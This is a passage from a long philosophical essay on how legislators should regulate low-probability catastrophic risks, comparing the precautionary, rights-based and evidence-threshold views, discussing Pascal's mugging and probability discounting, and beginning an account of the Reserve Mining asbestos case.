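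The objection succeeds against any principle that accepts bare possibilities, and it also casts doubt on the claim that ruin is infinitely bad. Defenders can avoid it by requiring positive evidence. David Resnik, for instance, would act only on plausible threats. He judges plausibility by criteria such as whether the hypothesis fits what scientists already know, whether it explains anything, and whether it has precedents or close analogies. A known chemical pathway from a pesticide to cancer would meet this standard, but the imaginary plague would not. Resnik sets no minimum probability and accepts that a threat can be plausible even if we think it almost impossible.

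### Peterson's inconsistency result

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that the principle fails even when everyone agrees which threats are credible. He started from a rule that he thought any supporter must accept. If two acts could lead to equally bad "fatal" outcomes, and one act is sufficiently more likely to do so, we should prefer the safer act, provided that the danger is not negligible. He then proved that nobody can follow this rule together with three other requirements:

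- *Total order:* we can rank all the options, without the ranking going round in a circle.
- *Dominance:* we never prefer an option to one that does at least as well however things turn out.
- *The Archimedean condition:* better odds of an ordinary benefit can exactly make up for some small increase in the chance of catastrophe.

Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, accepts Peterson's proof but disputes its premises. He observes that Peterson's framework requires a full list of possible outcomes, while many writers want the principle most when surprises are likely. Before scientists discovered that certain refrigerants destroy ozone, nobody would have listed ozone loss as a possible outcome. He also argues that people call an outcome fatal because no ordinary benefit could make up for it. A supporter of the principle who believes this would never have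 accepted the Archimedean condition, so the conflict between the principle and that condition is unsurprising.

In his third objection, a team can repair a leaking nuclear plant by one of two methods. Method Y would kill the team in one situation, which has a 10% probability. Method X would kill them in eight other situations, each with a 4% probability, for a total risk of 32%. Y is clearly safer, but Peterson's rule favors X because the rule compares only the most likely fatal situation for each method, 10% against 4%.

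Stefánsson replies that situations with the same outcomes should count as one, which gives the right answer here. He concedes that Peterson's rule could still go wrong when several different disasters are possible, so he applies it only where there is one. That is enough for his argument, because a general principle must be wrong if it leads to a bad choice in a simple case. The disagreement about trade-offs is harder to settle. Boyer-Kassem shows that a defender can escape the contradiction, but only by refusing to accept even a tiny increase in the risk of catastrophe for any ordinary benefit. Few defenders want to go that far. As Stefánsson notes, most people support research on artificial intelligence for benefits such as fewer traffic deaths, despite knowing of warnings that it could end in catastrophe.

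### The trouble with cut-offs

Stefánsson strengthens Peterson's result. Steel had objected that no one can say what would exactly offset a greater chance of catastrophe when the evidence is only "strong" or "weak". Stefánsson therefore assumes only that some benefit would be at least enough to offset some small increase. He argues that anyone who accepts such trade-offs needs a cut-off, either for differences in risk or for the level of risk, and that both kinds create problems.

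Suppose a legislator ignores any difference of less than 1 in 100,000 in the yearly chance of disaster. A company asks to expand its activity in 200 steps, each of which adds 1 in 200,000 to the risk and brings a large benefit. The legislator prefers each step to the one before. By the end, the risk has risen by 1 in 1,000, well above her cut-off, so she must also prefer the starting point to the finish. Her preferences are now circular, and someone could in theory charge her a little for each move around the circle until she was back where she began with less money.

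A fixed limit on the level of risk avoids the circle but can allow activities whose combined risk exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year and farmers want to use twenty chemicals, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing the same disaster. Each chemical is within the limit, but together they create a risk of about 1 in 5,000, even if they don't interact. Stefánsson concludes that a regulator could not safely judge applications one at a time and would have to consider every chemical that anyone might ever submit.

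She could instead keep a running total and stop granting approvals when it reached the limit. That seems workable, although she might then have to refuse a valuable chemical because a trivial one was approved earlier. Accumulated risk is easier to handle under the cost-benefit view, because twenty small expected losses add up to a larger one.

Supporters of precaution can respond by giving up one of Stefánsson's conditions. Steel takes the results to show which parts of standard decision theory a supporter must reject. Supporters can also limit the principle to cases of complete ignorance, where nobody can even judge which of two outcomes is more likely. The proofs do not cover those cases, but Stefánsson thinks we are almost never that ignorant.

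### When the principle gives definite advice

The objections leave a principle that can guide a legislator when four conditions hold:

- There is positive evidence of a way in which the activity could cause a catastrophe, and it meets a standard that the legislator would also apply to the dangers of the remedy.
- Some available remedy prevents the catastrophe or brings the risk within a stated safety target, without creating a comparable threat.
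- Society could tolerate the cost of the remedy if the threat turned out to be imaginary.
- Any cut-off applies to the combined risk from similar activities, so that many small approvals cannot add up to a large danger.

If the experts in the invented case can describe a credible mechanism, a precautionary legislator could restrict the activity even though the median estimate fails the cost-benefit test. She would choose the cap or the ban according to her safety target, and would waste at most $1 billion a year. If the activity were instead worth $1 trillion a year and millions of people would fall into poverty without it, the third condition would fail and the principle would no longer give her a definite answer. The cost-benefit test would still give her one. She should leave the activity alone, because the break-even probability would be 1 in 10 a year, a hundred times the top of the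 experts' range.

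## The rights view: who may impose a risk on whom

The cost-benefit and precautionary views both start from how bad a disaster would be and how likely it is. On the rights view, the legislator must also ask who would suffer it, whether those people agreed to the risk, and what they get in return. A climber who accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying on a mountain wrongs nobody. If a factory imposes the same risk on its neighbors without their consent, they have a complaint, even if its products are worth far more than the expected loss.

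### From Mill's "definite risk" to Feinberg's balance

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society should leave people alone in matters that concern only themselves. Once there is "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage" to someone else or to the public, he held, the matter belongs to morality or law rather than liberty. He thought society could tolerate "merely contingent" injury for the sake of freedom, where someone breaks no specific duty to the public and visibly hurts nobody but himself. For example, he thought nobody should be punished just for being drunk, but a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty.

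Mill didn't say how probable a harm must be before the risk counts as "definite", and his example of drunkenness is a poor guide to an industry that might kill strangers. The activity in the invented case plainly endangers the public, but the experts' estimates are so far apart that it is hard to say whether the danger is definite.

Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, gave a fuller rule in *Harm to Others* (1984). The graver a possible harm is, the less probable it needs to be before the state may prohibit the conduct that threatens it. The more valuable the conduct is, to the person engaging in it and to others, the more risk it is reasonable to accept. An ambulance driver may therefore drive at a speed that would be reckless for a teenager showing off to friends. Feinberg also wanted a prohibition to be necessary, so the state should not use one if another measure would work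 as well without imposing a greater burden.

This comes close to weighing expected loss against benefit, but without the numbers. Someone who takes rights seriously will object that it weighs one person's danger against another person's profit. They would say that however much the factory earns, its earnings don't give it permission to endanger the neighbors.

It is also unclear what the neighbors can complain of if nothing goes wrong. The legal article *Is risk a harm?* argues that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so imposing one makes them worse off whatever happens later. The philosopher Joseph Bowen points out that theorizing would be easier if imposing a risk were itself a harm, because many people think the state's use of power is legitimate only if it prevents harm. But it is hard to say what someone has lost if she never learned of the risk and it never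 affected her. Her complaint might instead be that the factory's owners acted as if her safety were theirs to risk.

### Nozick's question

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights is itself a violation of those rights.

If imposing any chance of serious harm on people violated their rights, every car journey would violate the rights of everyone near the road, because it slightly raises the probability that the driver will kill a pedestrian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on risk concludes that a right this strict would make human society impossible.

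The limit on permissible risk must then be somewhere above zero. A single cut-off probability for all harms seems too crude, since a 1 in 1,000 chance of a bruise is less serious than a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Nozick therefore considered a limit on the expected loss to each person, but he could not find a principled place to put it. In his natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If the limit is an expected loss of one penny, and a life is worth $5 million, nobody may add more than 1 in 500 million to a stranger's chance of dying. That would rule out much of ordinary life. If the limit is higher, defenders of the rights view have to explain why people may impose an expected loss of a dollar on a stranger but may not take a penny from him.

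How likely must a harm be before imposing the risk of it violates someone's rights? Nozick suspected that this is hard to answer partly because of how the question is framed. Probability varies continuously from 0 to 1, so any threshold will look arbitrary. He suggested that a better theory might start from some other feature of risky actions, but admitted that nobody had produced a satisfactory one.

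Without a line, he considered three ways to treat a risky activity:

- prohibit it and punish anyone who does it, even if no harm results
- allow it, provided that the person responsible compensates anyone who is actually harmed
- allow it, provided that the person responsible compensates everyone exposed to the risk

Paying everyone exposed to a risk seems fairest if imposing it is a wrong in itself, but working out and delivering the payments would be enormously expensive. Paying only the victims is much simpler, but it fails when the victim is dead or the person responsible has no money. Nozick also thought that compensation was not enough for some acts. People would dread having an arm broken even if they were guaranteed generous payment, and a society that allowed such acts for a fee would leave everyone afraid, including those who were never attacked. Many small risks together could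 also cause fear, even if none of them would alone.

### Paying the people who are stopped

Banning a risky activity can also harm the people it restricts. Nozick's example is a man with epilepsy who might drive all his life without hurting anyone. If the state forbids him to drive in order to protect others, he loses something that almost everyone else has. Nozick concluded that the people who become safer must compensate him, perhaps by paying for taxis.

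Under Nozick's principle of compensation, people who forbid an activity that only *might* cause harm must compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. To be disadvantaged is to be worse off than people normally are, not just worse off than one would have been without the ban. Suppose neighbors stop a manufacturer from using an efficient but very dangerous process. Nozick thinks they clearly owe him nothing as long as he has other profitable ways of working. If the dangerous process were the only way he could earn a living, perhaps they would owe him something.

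Likewise, a researcher is in the manufacturer's position if a government stops one of her experiments but she can run others. She has a stronger claim to compensation if it closes down the only field she is trained in. Nozick also distinguished dangers already under way from dangers that depend on someone's later decision to do wrong, and thought the state should not restrain a person in advance because of the second kind. On this view, the state might stop an experiment that could go wrong by itself, but not lock up a chemist because he might one day choose to poison someone.

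In the invented case, the principle can support a ban that the cost-benefit test rejects. Suppose $950 million of the yearly benefit goes to investors with plenty of other opportunities, and $50 million to workers who would lose their only livelihood. The public would owe the workers up to $50 million a year and the investors nothing. At the median estimate, a ban prevents an expected loss of $100 million a year, so the public could pay the workers and still gain. The cost-benefit test rejects the ban because it also counts the investors' $950 million.

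One objection is that the state either has a right to forbid the activity and owes nothing for doing so, or has no such right and should allow it. Nozick replies that the right may be conditional on paying compensation. This is reasonable, since many rights come with conditions, but the principle has two larger gaps. It compensates only people who are forbidden to act, so customers who lose a useful product get nothing, which is hard to accept if the product is a medicine. It also assumes that the risk is serious enough to prohibit, so it doesn't help a legislator decide which risks are.

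### Consent and fair exchange

Consent would remove the need for a line, because people can agree to risks of any size. Workers agree to risks when they accept higher wages for dangerous jobs. But a driver can't get the agreement of every pedestrian he might hit, and nobody knows in advance which of them he would need to ask. If drivers needed everyone's consent, any resident could veto all driving in town, according to the encyclopedia. A company that risks a global disaster would need the agreement of the whole world, and AI developers face the same difficulty.

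People also differ in how much they dislike risk. Researchers in a project at Stockholm University argue that the strength of a person's right against a risk should depend on her attitude to risk. This makes sense for a patient choosing between treatments. But when a danger falls on everyone at once, legislators can't give each person a different level of protection, so the most cautious person would in effect decide for everyone.

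Some philosophers ask instead what people *would* agree to. Charles Fried suggested that everyone would accept a pool of "normal" risks, in which each person may endanger others slightly and must let them do the same. Nozick objected that children who die from these risks never get to impose any in return. Others imagine people choosing rules for society before they know their own place in it. John Rawls thought they would use maximin, while John Harsanyi thought they would maximize expected well-being. Imagining a contract therefore doesn't settle the legislator's dispute between caution and averages.

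*Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (Hansson 2003) proposes, as the encyclopedia describes it, that everyone has a right not to be exposed by others to risks to her health or property, but that this right can be overridden. Hansson considers the exposure acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, but they all get to drive. In a modern society, people can also exchange different kinds of risks and benefits, so someone who never drives might accept the risks of traffic because trucks bring her food.

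Under Hansson's rule, the legislator has an alternative to banning the activity. If only investors in one country profit from it, people elsewhere bear the risk without benefiting. Sharing the profits with them could make the activity acceptable, even though its probability of disaster and its total in the cost-benefit test would stay the same. The weakness is that someone must still judge whether the system works to each person's advantage, which for a rare disaster means comparing that person's share of the benefits with a very uncertain probability.

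### Judging a risk before or after it falls

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an action is permissible only if we can justify it to each person it affects. They compare people's complaints one at a time and do not add them up, so a million mild headaches never outweigh one death. They disagree about how to measure a complaint when the harm is uncertain.

Suppose an activity gives each of a million people a benefit worth $50 a year and a one-in-a-million yearly chance of death. If a life is valued at $5 million, the risk costs each person $5 a year. On the *ex ante* view, whether people have a complaint depends on their prospects beforehand. Everyone's prospects are $45 a year better, so nobody has a complaint and the activity is permissible. On the *ex post* view, complaints depend on what eventually happens to people. Somebody will probably die, and the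 activity is impermissible because that person's loss is far greater than the $50 a year that anyone else would lose under a ban.

*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) defends the ex ante view. The view's main advantage is that it permits useful activities like driving and air travel, which are worth the risk for each individual even though they will almost certainly kill someone.

Critics reply that the ex ante view makes too much depend on what we happen to know. For example, the activity might be deadly only to people with a rare allergy, which exactly one of the million has. Before anyone is tested, each person's chance of dying is one in a million, so the activity is permissible. If a test then identifies the person with the allergy, she faces certain death, and her complaint is strong enough to rule out the activity. Yet the activity would kill the same person with or without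 the test. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, counts this dependence on people's identities among the problems of the ex ante view. Rüger, in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, argues that the view's implications are so hard to accept that contractualists should judge risks ex post. A defender can answer that everyone had a good reason to agree to the activity before the test, and that one person had an overwhelming reason to refuse afterwards.

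The ex post view appears to forbid driving. *The Luckless and the Doomed* argues that the view is still viable and explores how it could permit such activities. The view also can't judge an act by its outcome alone. In an example from the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics*, an engineer lets a heavy load cross a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing. He is wrong to take that chance, even though the bridge holds.

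Compensation is also a problem for the ex ante view. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* points out that if an activity was justified to everyone beforehand, it is unclear why anyone who later suffers from it should be owed money. Yet most people think that driving should be legal and that a pedestrian injured by a car is owed something.

Two proposals try to combine the views' advantages. Suikkanen would count both the harms people eventually suffer and the risks they live under. Steuwer, in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, would discount a complaint for objective chance but not for our ignorance. On this proposal, the person with the allergy has a full complaint even before the test, because she was always going to die, while someone exposed to a truly random danger has only a small one.

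Steuwer's distinction is attractive but hard to apply to many tail risks. The laws of physics presumably determine whether a collider can produce a planet-destroying strangelet. Everyone has a full complaint against switching the collider on if it can and will produce one, and nobody has any complaint if it can't. A legislator who doesn't know which is true still needs a rule for deciding what to do.

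### One death or a million

These disputes concern the strength of one person's claim, but people who fear catastrophes also care about how many die together. Suppose again that each of a million people faces a one-in-a-million chance of death. The risk may be scattered, so that each person's fate is independent of the others', or shared, so that either everyone dies or nobody does.

| | Scattered risk | Shared risk |
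|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of death | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Average number of deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that nobody dies | 37% | 99.9999% |
| Chance that at least one person dies | 63% | 1 in a million |
| Chance that ten or more die | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in a million |
| Chance that everyone dies | practically zero | 1 in a million |

Many people think the shared risk is worse than the scattered one. The ex ante view can't explain why, because each person has the same prospects in both versions. Adding up expected deaths can't explain it either, because the average is one in both. An ex post contractualist who weighs a death by the chance that somebody will suffer it would judge the scattered risk worse, because somebody will probably die of it, while almost certainly nobody will die of the shared one.

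One reply is that the shared risk isn't worse. The average loss is the same, and a shared fate is in one way better, because no one is sacrificed while the others benefit. Anyone who accepts this must give up a common kind of caution about large disasters. The Stanford encyclopedia gives the example of preferring a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies to a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die, and treats this preference as morally reasonable even though the first risk causes twice as many deaths on average.

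A rights theorist could instead argue that the claims are not equal. Someone who dies of the shared risk may also lose her family, her city and whatever she was working on, all of which would survive her if she died of the scattered risk, so she has more to complain about. But grief is a reason to think the scattered risk is worse, because its victims leave people to mourn them, and no one among the million would survive the shared risk to mourn.

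Harm to people outside the group is a better reason. If the million are the population of a city, its destruction would ruin suppliers elsewhere and strand outside patients who relied on its hospitals. One death would cause outsiders almost none of this harm. Each outsider therefore has a claim against the shared risk that he doesn't have against the scattered one, and under the rights view this claim can count without adding lives together. This reply weakens as the disaster grows, because a larger disaster leaves fewer outsiders, and human extinction would leave none.

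Appealing to future people does not easily fill the gap when the risk is extinction. They can't consent to a risk taken today or impose one on us in return, so they are in a worse position than the children in Fried's pool. If a disaster leaves them a poisoned or much poorer world, they will have a straightforward complaint. But after extinction there would be no future people to complain, and if the disaster doesn't happen, the people born later will have lost nothing. Some philosophers would give claims to people who might never exist, but then it is hard to see why couples who decide against having children do not violate someone's rights.

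It seems better to admit that human extinction would be a loss beyond the wrong done to each person who died. A legislator who accepts this can still use the rights view to decide who may impose a risk and who deserves compensation. But she has to rely on something other than individual claims to decide how much more caution extinction calls for than a million separate deaths.

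## The evidence-threshold view: leave the activity free until the risk is shown to be large enough

Someone who wants to open a business or run an experiment doesn't normally have to prove first that it is harmless. Supporters of the evidence-threshold view want the law to stay that way. People who favor a restriction must produce the evidence for it, and the activity remains legal until they have produced enough.

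### The presumption of liberty

Adam Thierer, an American writer on technology policy, calls this default "permissionless innovation". In *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), he defines it as the idea that governments should generally allow experiments with new technologies and business models unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm to society. If problems develop, people can deal with them later. In his Mercatus Center book *Permissionless Innovation*, he prefers education, social pressure and the enforcement of existing law to a system of permits.

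One argument for the presumption is that people can quickly think of endless ways for a product to cause harm, but ruling one out may take years of research. If inventors had to rule out all of them first, they would never start.

The costs of a restriction, by contrast, are certain, like the $1 billion a year that a ban costs in the invented case. Defenders of innovation often add the future inventions that a ban would prevent, but those are as speculative as the harms, so it would be inconsistent to count them while dismissing the harms.

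Thierer also relies on people's ability to correct mistakes. Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* quotes him as saying that a strict precautionary principle would have banned planes, trains and automobiles at the start, when all were dangerous, and that only trial and error made them safer. The article adds that his approach leaves room for testing, certification and even some regulation. His examples support trial and error for ordinary accidents, since an early plane crash killed the people on board and left engineers a wreck to examine. They support it much less for a disaster that nobody survives, or for harm like that from asbestos, which stays hidden for decades.

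### Turning a burden of proof into a probability

Anyone who decides whether the evidence makes a "compelling case" for restriction is implicitly choosing how probable the harm must be, even though the standard sounds as if it needs no numbers.

Let p be the probability that the activity will cause the disaster. Let a be the cost of restricting it when it is harmless, and b the cost of permitting it when it is harmful. A restriction is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × a. The expected cost of permission is p × b. The legislator should therefore restrict the activity when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × a, which simplifies to

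p > a ÷ (a + b)

If wrongful restriction and wrongful permission are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. William Blackstone's maxim says it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. This makes wrongful restriction ten times as bad as wrongful permission, which gives a threshold of about 91%. If wrongful permission is 99 times as bad as wrongful restriction, the threshold is 1%.

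In the invented case, a is $1 billion. If the disaster happens, permission costs $10 trillion minus the $1 billion the activity earned, so b is $9.999 trillion. The threshold is $1 billion ÷ $10 trillion, or 1 in 10,000, the same as the break-even probability. A legislator who required a probability of 1% before banning the activity would be treating a wrongful ban as if it cost about $100 billion a year.

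Her reason might be that the loss of freedom matters in itself, or that officials exaggerate dangers because voters blame them for disasters but never for inventions that fail to appear. She could also argue that b is smaller than it looks. If early signs of trouble would let the government stop the activity after 1% of the damage, or $100 billion, the threshold would rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. Much of the case for the presumption of liberty therefore depends on whether people could notice and stop the particular harm in time.

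The formula gives the same result for a guess of 2% as for a well-tested estimate of 2%, so supporters of the evidence-threshold view can also require p to rest on good evidence. If nobody can estimate p, the burden of proof still determines whether the activity is restricted.

### Pascal's mugging

The threshold falls toward zero as b grows, so opponents of a technology can overcome any presumption in its favor by describing a worse disaster, unless some probabilities are too small to count however bad the harm would be. This kind of cut-off, called a de minimis threshold, is separate from the burden of proof because it doesn't depend on a or b.

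Philosophers usually motivate the claim with Pascal's mugging, a story that Nick Bostrom published in 2009 and Kosonen (2022) retells in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*. A stranger asks Pascal for ten livres and promises him a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension in return. Pascal is almost certain that the stranger is lying. But if he thinks every reward, however large, has some chance of being delivered, the stranger can keep raising the offer until its expected value exceeds ten livres. Pascal could answer that bigger promises are less believable, but this works only if their probability falls at least as fast as the reward grows.

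Pascal can't easily avoid the problem by setting the probability to exactly zero. Under the standard rule for updating beliefs, someone who starts at zero stays there whatever he observes, so Pascal wouldn't change his mind even if he visited the Seventh Dimension.

In a later version by Dylan Balfour, a man in a pub tells Pascal that a secret organization is preparing a disease that will make the Earth uninhabitable. He says the brewery that makes his favorite ale also develops vaccines and needs £2 for its electricity bill. He has forgotten his wallet, so Pascal may save humanity by buying him a pint. A legislator is in a similar position when a campaigner tells her that a product has some chance, however small, of ending the world.

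### Ignoring very small probabilities

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714 treating very small probabilities as zero. Others suggested specific thresholds, which Kosonen collects. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, because that was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, and reasonable men of that age did not worry about it. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death for men aged 47 and 37. The philosopher Bradley Monton uses about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of tossing fifty tails in a row, but thinks others may reasonably choose differently.

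In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Monton argues that people who always follow expected values will, in some cases, very probably end up needlessly poor and close to death. Monton answers the usual defense, that gains and losses average out over many decisions, by pointing out that we live only once, and too briefly to expect to win a one-in-a-trillion gamble.

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, accepts that this is a good reason for caution when only the gambler's own life is at stake. He finds it less convincing in ethics, because countless people make decisions that affect the world, and even very unlikely gambles pay off if enough people take them. A government falls between these two cases. It makes thousands of safety decisions, so ordinary risks do average out, but human extinction would leave no later decisions to average it against.

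Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* offers a reason that fits the evidence-threshold view better. It argues that our evidence is usually too coarse to give a definite probability for a very unlikely outcome, so we are sometimes justified in rounding that probability down to zero. But coarse evidence doesn't show that a probability is small. Someone who can't tell 1 in a billion from 1 in a trillion may be unable to rule out 1 in a million either.

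### Where to set the cut-off

Buffon's figure is for a single day. A man who ignored that risk every day for a year would be ignoring about a 3.6% chance of death. In the invented case, the experts' median estimate is below Buffon's cut-off over one year but above it over a century. Anyone who proposes a cut-off must therefore also specify a period.

The risks people ordinarily ignore are also a poor guide to which risks they should ignore. In one experiment Wilkinson cites, some people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were as likely to convict when the fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was 1 in a million.

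Lowering the cut-off doesn't fully solve the original problem. Kosonen notes that even under Monton's tiny cut-off, a gamble with odds of 1 in 2 quadrillion can outweigh any guaranteed benefit if the prize is large enough. Accepting that gamble seems no more sensible than accepting one with slightly worse odds. A vague cut-off might seem less arbitrary, but a regulator who has to approve or refuse an application needs a definite cut-off.

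### How to divide up risks

Suppose a regulator ignores any risk below 1 in 100,000, and 10,000 companies each apply to do something with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. She approves them all. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

Unlike Stefánsson's farm chemicals, these activities could cause 10,000 completely different disasters, so the regulator would need a running total for everything she licenses.

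A large risk can also look negligible when it is divided into small enough parts. Kosonen gives the example of human extinction from an asteroid that strikes between one and two in the afternoon on 4 January 2055. A catastrophe with a 1 in 10 chance of happening this century has, on average, only about a 1 in 9 million chance of happening in any particular hour, so ignoring the risk in every hour would mean ignoring the whole risk.

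"Tail discounting" avoids this trick. The decision-maker ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends of the list, where the combined probability is below the cut-off. The chances of extinction in different hours are therefore counted together. But tail discounting still goes wrong when new information arrives in stages. Kosonen (2024) argues in *Probability discounting and money pumps* that this is true of discounting in general.

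For example, suppose a regulator ignores any risk below 1 in 10,000. A chemical plant has a 1 in 10 chance of standing on a geological fault, and if it does, the chance of a disaster is 1 in 2,000. The overall risk is 1 in 20,000, so she ignores it. She knows that if a survey finds a fault, the risk will be 1 in 2,000 and she will order expensive reinforcement. Because she ignores the risk today, she sees that order as a 10% chance of wasting money. She would pay a small sum now for a rule that stopped her from giving it, even though she would think the order right once a fault was found. She could avoid the payment by resolving to ignore the survey, but then the plant would stay unreinforced if a fault were found.

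A more selective rule might ignore small probabilities only when they cause trouble. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* argues that any procedure for picking out those cases leads either to verdicts as extreme as the ones it was meant to prevent or to circular preferences. Discounting also has an odd side effect. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that someone who assigns a possibility zero probability will not take any bet on it. A government that ignored a disaster in this way would refuse to spend even a dollar on insurance that paid out trillions if the disaster happened.

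### The Beckstead–Thomas dilemma

A cleverer theory would still have problems. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) prove, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, that every theory has one of three unattractive implications.

In their story, a dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, and the man accepts. The next ticket gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each seems well worth it. After 50,000 trades, the man has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and he dies that night.

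A theory that rules out one of the trades is *timid*. It implies that, at some point, no increase in the prize can make up for a tiny loss of probability. If a theory is not timid, a large enough prize can always make the next trade an improvement, and finitely many trades can bring the probability as low as we like. If the theory is also *transitive*, meaning that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, the last ticket must be better than the first. The theory is then *reckless*, because it implies that any certain benefit is worth giving up for a minute chance of a sufficiently large one. The only way to avoid both timidity and recklessness is to give up transitivity, and then the tickets can't be ranked consistently.

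The argument works for harms too. A 99.9% chance of losing ten lives seems worse than the certain loss of one, a 99.8% chance of losing 100 seems worse still, and so on. A reckless legislator would eventually sacrifice a million people for certain to remove a tiny chance of a vast enough disaster. With only eight billion people now alive, though, the devil's sequence ends after nine steps, with the probability still above 99%. Trades that add fewer deaths for each drop in probability would let the sequence reach lower probabilities, but the dilemma is most troubling for people who count enormous future populations.

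Ignoring small probabilities is an extreme form of timidity. A legislator who ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000 would rather accept a 1 in 10,001 chance that everyone dies than a 1 in 9,999 chance that one person does. Beckstead and Thomas consider this kind of preference untenable, and it is hard to disagree.

Timidity can also come from an upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be. This avoids the cut-off, but how much good we could do on Earth would then depend on how well things had gone elsewhere. If enough people had lived wonderful lives in distant galaxies, the universe's total value would already be near the limit, and ending extreme poverty here would add almost nothing.

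Recklessness also has problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless theory can rank a gamble with an endless list of possible prizes above every prize on the list, so that whatever a player wins, he would swap it for another try. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) that formal decision theory is only a tool, which we can rationally set aside when the values become huge. His advice is sensible in a thought experiment about bargaining with the devil, but a legislator would still need to know how large a disaster has to be before she sets the theory aside.

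### Wilkinson's defense of long shots

Wilkinson accepts the reckless option, which he calls fanaticism. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one person from malaria, or on research that has an almost negligible chance of one day making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson thinks the research is the better option. He concedes that this is very counterintuitive, but argues that the alternatives are worse.

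The argument like the devil's is the weakest of his reasons, since he admits that someone might refuse one of the trades. He puts more weight on the strange ways in which opponents of fanaticism must compare gambles. Their rankings may depend on remote events that nobody can affect, such as how people lived in ancient Egypt. They may also have to decline to adopt a ranking of two gambles that they already know they would adopt if they learned more. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends the argument about Egypt at greater length against recent objections.

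One can reject anti-fanaticism without accepting Wilkinson's view. According to an online summary of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney criticizes the anti-fanatics but leaves room for a middle position, on which some gambles have no definite ranking and people may choose either way. Even on Wilkinson's view, a legislator doesn't have to act on every warning of catastrophe. As Manson pointed out, a precaution might cause a catastrophe too, and she can't use Wilkinson's argument to estimate either probability.

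### Which risks a cut-off would exclude

Many of the dangers that governments argue about are too probable for these cut-offs to matter. The table compares the three historical and modern cut-offs with estimates that Kosonen collects for the next 100 years. The first three estimates are the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 figures for an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

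| Danger in the next 100 years | Estimate | Buffon: 1 in 10,000 | Condorcet: 1 in 144,768 | Monton: 1 in 2 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that humans fail to align with their values | 1 in 10 | counts | counts | counts |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | counts | counts | counts |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1 million | ignored | ignored | counts |
| Extinction from an asteroid over 10 km wide | 1 in 15 billion | ignored | ignored | counts |

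Such estimates may not be trustworthy, but a skeptic would have to lower Ord's figure for AI a thousandfold to reach Buffon's cut-off. Kosonen also cites an estimate of at least 1 in 1,000 for an AI catastrophe, which its authors call very conservative. That is still ten times Buffon's cut-off.

The cut-offs also exclude the wrong things. Buffon's cut-off would exclude Posner's two-kilometer asteroid, at about 1 in 250,000 a year, although astronomers can measure that danger. Monton's cut-off would exclude Pascal's mugger if Pascal thought him incredible enough, but it would not exclude the strangelet, even at Brookhaven's lowest figure of 1 in 500 billion a year. A cut-off low enough to be safe will therefore settle few real disputes about restrictions.

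An opponent of a restriction can still argue that the law would hardly change the total risk. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 and one country's law would remove a hundredth of it, the law reduces the probability by 1 in 100,000, which Buffon would ignore. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, considers this argument and denies that it defeats the case for protecting future generations. She imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defense systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting it. If every operator ignores that chance, the asteroid will almost certainly strike, although together they would probably have stopped it. She suggests that the operators should ask what they can achieve as a group, but admits that this makes each operator's duty depend on what strangers can do. That objection has little force for a legislature, because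 coordinating strangers is a large part of its job. If a hundred countries each rejected such a law because its effect was negligible, the whole 1 in 1,000 risk would remain.

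## Where courts and regulators have drawn the line

Judges and regulators have often had to decide before anyone could establish the probabilities. They usually start from the words of a statute or the traditional rules for injunctions rather than a theory of risk, but most of their rules resemble one of the four views or combine several.

### Asbestos in Lake Superior

From 1955, the Reserve Mining Company crushed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and flushed about 67,000 tons of waste a day into Lake Superior under a state permit. The federal government sued over water pollution in 1972, and a year later the plaintiffs began to argue that the waste contained fibers almost identical to asbestos. About 200,000 people drank water from the lake. Workers who inhale asbestos get cancer more often than other people, but nobody knew whether swallowing small amounts was dangerous.

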